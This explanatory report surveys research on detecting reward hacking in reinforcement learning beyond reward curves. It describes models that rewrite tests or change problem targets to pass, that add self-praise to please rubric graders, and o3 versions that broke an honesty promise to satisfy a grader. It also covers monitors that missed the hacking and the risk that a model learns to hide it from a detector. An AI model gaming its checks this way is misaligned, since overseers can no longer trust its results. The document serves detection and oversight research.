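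Lambert and colleagues then searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They took a pole-balancing model with a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, which contains about 1 percent of its weights. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on held-out data from the agent's own behavior improved slightly. The planned actions looked similar except at one moment, when a small change in the model led to a very different outcome. This shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

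Giving more weight to transitions near the best trajectory improved control when training data were scarce, but it requires knowing that trajectory in advance.

*Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) compared two selection rules for MOPO, an algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned dynamics model. One rule chose the dynamics model by its validation loss. The other trained a policy in each model and chose the policy with the highest return estimated from the logged data. The table shows the total reward from each rule's choice among 150 candidate models.

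| Task | Best model | Chosen by validation loss | Chosen by estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,073 | 821 | 495 |
| Walker2d | 4,002 | 39 | 3,618 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,607 | 5,978 | 4,355 |

Validation loss did better on two tasks but failed almost completely on Walker2d. Neither rule came close to the best model on Hopper.

Yang and colleagues therefore allow a few trials in the real environment. Their method trains a policy in one dynamics model, runs it for a few episodes, and uses the result to decide which model to try next, assuming that similar models lead to similar returns. It chose better models than the offline rules did, using around 20 to 50 episodes on various tasks. The trials still carry the risks that lead developers to choose models offline, and the method doesn't guarantee that the policies it tries are safe.

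## Does the reward curve reveal what the loss curve hides?

A reward curve shows whether a policy is collecting more reward, which no loss curve does reliably, but it can't show whether the policy earns that reward in the way people intended. In experiments that recorded both the training reward and the quality people wanted, the reward kept rising while the quality stalled or fell, and the reward curve alone didn't show when this began.

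### What the reward curve measures

The average reward in a batch of fresh episodes is a direct estimate of the policy's return. It doesn't depend on a critic, a Bellman equation or another policy's data, so it avoids most of the gaps between the logged loss and return. A rise in average reward from 0.3 to 0.5 on the same problems means the policy earns more, which a change in policy loss or entropy doesn't show. The sampling error is easy to calculate. With 1,000 independent answers that each earn 0 or 1, the standard error is at most 0.016.

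The reward curve can rise without the model getting better at the task. The average reward rises if later batches contain easier problems. Many programmed rewards also include a small bonus for something like correct formatting, which a model can learn to earn before it improves at the task itself. Developers can check for both by scoring the model on a fixed set of problems and logging each part of the reward separately.

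The gap between the programmed reward and the intended behavior is harder to close. The software computes the curve from the programmed reward alone, so the same policies would produce the same curve even if people had wanted something else.

### Why optimizing a proxy can help and then hurt

A *proxy* reward only approximates what people want, while the *true reward* would capture it exactly. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of how this happens.

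They describe a policy by its discounted occupancy, $\eta^\pi(s,a)$, which measures how often it takes each action in each state. The expected return under any reward $R$ is then a weighted sum:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The achievable occupancies form a shape with flat sides and corners, and each reward function points in one direction through it. Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise at first. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it must turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

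Suppose a robot spends its time cleaning thoroughly, cleaning quickly or waiting. The programmed reward counts finished rooms, so it gives 1 for a thorough hour, 2 for a quick hour and 0 for waiting. The owners value these hours at 2, 1 and 0. The three shares of time add up to 1, so only each value's difference from the average of the three matters. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1, −1) for the programmed reward and (1, 0, −1) for the owners' values, and the angle between these two directions is 60 degrees.

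| Share of time: thorough, quick, waiting | Programmed reward per hour | Value to the owners per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the robot can raise its programmed reward fastest by replacing waiting with quick cleaning, which the owners also prefer to waiting. Once it no longer waits, it can raise the reward further only by replacing thorough cleaning with quick cleaning.

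The programmed reward rises throughout, by 0.67 in the first stretch but only 0.33 in the second. The same slowdown would occur if the owners really did want as many finished rooms as possible, so it isn't a warning sign. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path, the proxy's gain per unit of change in the occupancy only falls, whatever the true reward is.

They do, however, derive a stopping rule for people who can put an upper limit on how wrong the proxy might be. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible value. In the robot example, the gain per unit of change in the second stretch is half the initial gain. With a limit of 60 degrees, the threshold is about 0.87, so the rule stops training after the first stretch, when the value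 to the owners is highest. If the owners wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34, and training would continue until the value had fallen back to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on grid worlds, trees and randomly generated decision processes, using random pairs of reward functions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3 percent figure comes from small artificial problems, so it doesn't measure how often language models fail in this way.

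An overseer may have no basis for choosing $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it by having experts judge some of the agent's behavior, which requires access to the true reward in at least some cases. The rule also requires the policy's occupancy, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

### Experiments that record both rewards

Developers of language models rarely know the true reward, so researchers have built tasks where they can compute it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it.

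The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the training reward by changing the problem or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. For example, one model couldn't make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

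Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO. Two of them learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models on solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, which is a common preparatory step. They kept only the roughly 15,600 solutions that passed the test, but 1.2 percent of those had passed by cheating.

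After this step, susceptible models started hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation of one 7-billion-parameter model, 96 percent of answers were hacks, so the model passed the test at least 96 percent of the time but solved at most 4 percent of the problems. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family hardly hacked. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78.

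In the models that hacked most, the hacking began when the true reward plateaued or dropped. An overseer who couldn't see the true reward curve would have missed this sign.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with no single right answer, such as responding to health questions. A language model grades each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The researchers created a known flaw by adding 0.5 to the grade whenever a response had a particular quirk, such as praising itself. They logged the grade with and without this bonus. The grade without it, which they call the clean reward, is still one model's judgment, so it is only a stand-in for real quality.

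Training a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets with four quirks each led to hacking in six of the eight runs. Hacking counted as starting at the first step where both the gap between the two grades and the share of high-scoring responses with the quirk passed set thresholds. The table also gives each trained model's score on a related test, either IFBench for instructions or HealthBench for health questions.

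| Training data | Rewarded quirk | Onset (step) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health questions | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
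| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Hacking therefore left it worse than before training in four of the six runs, and erased most of the gain from training in the other two. A later onset didn't mean less damage, since self-praise had the latest onset and the lowest score on both datasets.

Hacking tended to start earlier when the quirk was already correlated with good responses. During the first 60 steps on the instruction data, the odds that a response contained the rewarded words were 1.09 times as high for successful responses as for unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a quirk often appears in good responses, training reinforces both.

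### Can the training reward alone mark the onset?

In the rubric experiments, the average training reward was the clean reward plus 0.5 times the share of responses with the quirk. If the training reward rises from 0.60 to 0.85, the clean reward may have risen by 0.25 with no hacking, or fallen by 0.05 while the quirk spread from none to 60 percent of responses. Both cases can produce the same reward curve at every step.

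Hacking can spread without changing the reward curve. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems where code earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that the model could exploit. An honest solution and a successful hack both earned 3.5. If the share of honest solutions falls from 40 to 10 percent while the share of hacks rises from 0 to 30 percent, together they still contribute the same amount to the average reward.

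A sudden rise in reward is still a good reason to read the model's answers. In five of the six rubric runs with hacking, the quirk spread rapidly in the 100 steps after onset. In the sixth, which rewarded a format that was hard for the model to produce, the quirk took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 percent of responses, so there might be no sudden rise to notice. A sudden rise can also occur when a model discovers a better honest method.

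Wang and colleagues also tested whether automated monitors could identify when the hacking began. One monitor read the model's reasoning at each step, and the other also received the training reward. Both missed the hacking in three of the six runs. In the other three, their estimates of when it began were off by a total of 217 steps for the first monitor and 300 for the second, so having the reward didn't help.

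An AI agent that compared responses from early and late in training did much better. It could search the logged responses, form a hypothesis about a quirk and count how often the quirk appeared. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. It could see the training reward, but not the clean reward or the list of quirks. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it didn't measure the agent's false alarm rate. The approach also requires developers to save the model's responses throughout training, not just averages.

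### Comparing training reward with held-out reward

Ghosh and colleagues look for reward hacking by comparing the training reward with the reward on held-out problems. They fit a curve to each to estimate its starting level $R_0$ and its plateau $R_\infty$, then calculate how far each has progressed:

$$u(t) = \frac{R(t)-R_0}{R_\infty-R_0}$$

The plot shows held-out progress against training progress. The points lie on the diagonal if the two rewards approach their plateaus at the same pace, and below it if held-out progress lags.

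A second measure shows when the lag appears. If a reward approaches its plateau exponentially, $-\log(R_\infty-R(t))$ is a straight line whose slope $\lambda$ is the rate of approach. The *coupling ratio* divides the held-out rate by the size of the training rate:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda_{\text{held-out}}}{|\lambda_{\text{train}}|}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the two rewards approach their plateaus at the same rate, and a ratio near 0 means that the held-out reward has almost stopped approaching its plateau while the training reward continues. Ghosh and colleagues estimate both rates within a moving window, but two points are enough to show the calculation:

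| | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reward at step 500 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Estimated plateau | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Progress $u$ at step 500 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Distance from plateau, start to step 500 | 0.60 to 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.25 |
| Rate $\lambda$ per step | $\ln(4)/500 = 0.0028$ | $\ln(1.6)/500 = 0.0009$ |

The coupling ratio is $\ln(1.6)/\ln(4) \approx 0.34$, so the held-out reward is approaching its plateau at about a third of the training rate.

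Both measures compare timing and ignore the size of the improvement. Suppose the held-out reward instead reaches 0.275 by step 500 and plateaus at 0.30. Its progress is again 0.75 and the coupling ratio is 1, although the held-out reward has risen by only 0.075 and the training reward by 0.45. Plotting the two rewards without normalizing them would make this gap obvious.

The measures also depend on plateau values, which nobody knows until late in a run. If the training plateau in the table were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the ratio would be 0.20 instead of 0.34. As the training reward levels off, its rate approaches zero and the ratio becomes unstable, so Ghosh and colleagues advise ignoring the ratio late in training.

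Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures on three models that learned to solve grade-school math problems. Two models, trained with four answers per prompt, had ratios below 1 throughout training, which they interpret as reward hacking. The third model, trained with 16 answers per prompt, had a ratio near 1 for most of the run. However, held-out rewards were available only every 100 steps, and the fitted curves described them poorly in the runs with four answers per prompt, the same runs that produced the low ratios.

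Held-out reward can also rise slowly for a more ordinary reason, such as the model memorizing features of the training problems. The reward in these experiments checked the final answer, and the held-out reward appears to use the same check. If that check had a flaw, the model could exploit it on both sets of problems, and the ratio would stay near 1. In the arithmetic game, for example, rewriting the test works as well on new problems as on old ones.

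To detect reward hacking with these measures, an overseer therefore needs a held-out reward without the training reward's flaws. Hidden tests or expert review could provide one, but neither is available for every task. Held-out TD error is not a substitute because it is computed from the same programmed reward.

### Looking for hacking in the model's gradients

Another approach examines individual answers and doesn't need a trustworthy reward. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from the hypothesis that a model's internal computations differ when it exploits a loophole, even if its written reasoning looks sound. Their method, GRIFT, has four steps:

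1. For each answer, calculate the gradient that would make the model more likely to write it, using small sets of added weights in five layers of the network.
2. Compress this gradient into a short list of numbers, the *fingerprint*.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Inspect the 16 answers nearest the center of each cluster to decide which cluster represents hacking.

An answer's score then depends on its distance from the two centers.

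The researchers tested GRIFT on math and programming problems with the answer disguised in the prompt, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a model could get right by guessing. On the math and programming problems, they could identify hacking by replacing the disguised answer with a wrong one. If the model's answer changed from correct to wrong, the model had relied on the disguised answer.

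The F1 score measures a method's accuracy by combining the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. On this measure, GRIFT scored about 80 percent on both logic and programming. A language model that read the written reasoning scored about 40 percent on logic and 10 percent on programming. On mathematics, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became common.

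GRIFT performed worse once more than 90 percent of answers were hacks, because its clustering method tends to create groups of similar size. An overseer who starts checking too late could therefore miss the hacking. GRIFT also requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts can't use it. Finally, a person or another model must recognize hacking in the inspected examples, as strong language models did in the experiments. If neither those models nor a human expert can recognize the hacks, the clusters can't be labeled reliably.

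Deng and colleagues note that using a successful detector as part of the training reward can teach a model to hide its hacking, which makes the detector less informative.

### Forecasting hacking before training starts

Deng and colleagues instead try to predict when hacking will become dominant, so that developers can choose safer settings before an expensive run. They define this point as the first training step when at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

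For each training problem, the simulator SimHack tracks the probabilities that the model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It doesn't represent the model's weights. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then updates them. It also updates the probabilities for other problems, because learning to hack one problem can make hacking more likely elsewhere. SimHack estimates the size of these effects from earlier training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible times when hacking could begin.

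In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of settings not used in the fitting, and compared the predictions with 10 real runs of each combination.

| Forecast | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
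| Five real runs with the same settings | 23.5% | 0.67 |

If the real median onset were step 200, an error of 11.3 percent would be about 23 steps. SimHack did better than five real runs because onsets vary so much between repeated runs that a median from only five is noisy.

A model's hacking rate before training was not enough to predict when hacking would become dominant. Some models that rarely hacked at first reached that point sooner than models that hacked more often. Giving a model more attempts at each problem could bring that point forward, probably because the model had more chances to discover a hack. Starting with easy problems also made hacking dominant earlier than many other problem orders did.

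Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four promising problem orders and tested them in real training. On average, the onset came 96.6 percent later than with four standard orders. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before the onset.

These forecasts need a detector that labels hacks correctly and earlier runs in the same environment, on problems from the same pool. The experiments used two known loopholes, one that let the model write its own tests and another that let it write code to fit visible examples. An overseer facing an unknown loophole has no such labels, and SimHack would count undetected hacks as correct or ordinary answers. The threshold for onset is also high, so a developer who stopped at the predicted onset would already have a model that hacked about half the time.

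### What oversight in practice adds

Companies are starting to leave some monitoring of training runs to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents handle the company's research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time when writing code that serves models to users.

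With a success rate of 79 percent, agents still fail about one monitoring task in five. That rate also doesn't show that they can detect reward hacking. An agent can notice a crash or a sudden drop in reward from the curves alone, but it needs other evidence, such as the model's answers or an independent test, to judge whether a rising reward reflects the intended behavior. The rubric experiments suggest that agents can use saved answers well if they compare answers from different stages of training.

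An overseer may remain uncertain even with much broader evidence than a training curve. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three threats, according to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

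If an overseer's case for safety depends on the model having limited capabilities, a rising reward curve isn't reassuring in itself, because it may mean that the model is becoming more capable.

A reward curve also may not show why a model behaves well. A model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because it expects a reward from the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so they can have the same training curve and the same held-out reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them.

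The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on artificial documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then give both copies the same task. If the copies behave differently, the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader wants. The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

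| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied. Behavior changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader.

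Højmark and colleagues found that training a different model to hack its tests increased its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully replace measuring this shift. In separate evaluations, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of cases, but their final actions followed the grader's preference in 39 to 42 percent.

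These results show that a model can become more dependent on the grader as its training continues. They don't show that every reward curve hides such a change, because the researchers used versions of o3 without safety training and gave them false beliefs. To check for this change, an overseer needs saved versions of the model and permission to fine-tune them, because a log of rewards isn't enough.
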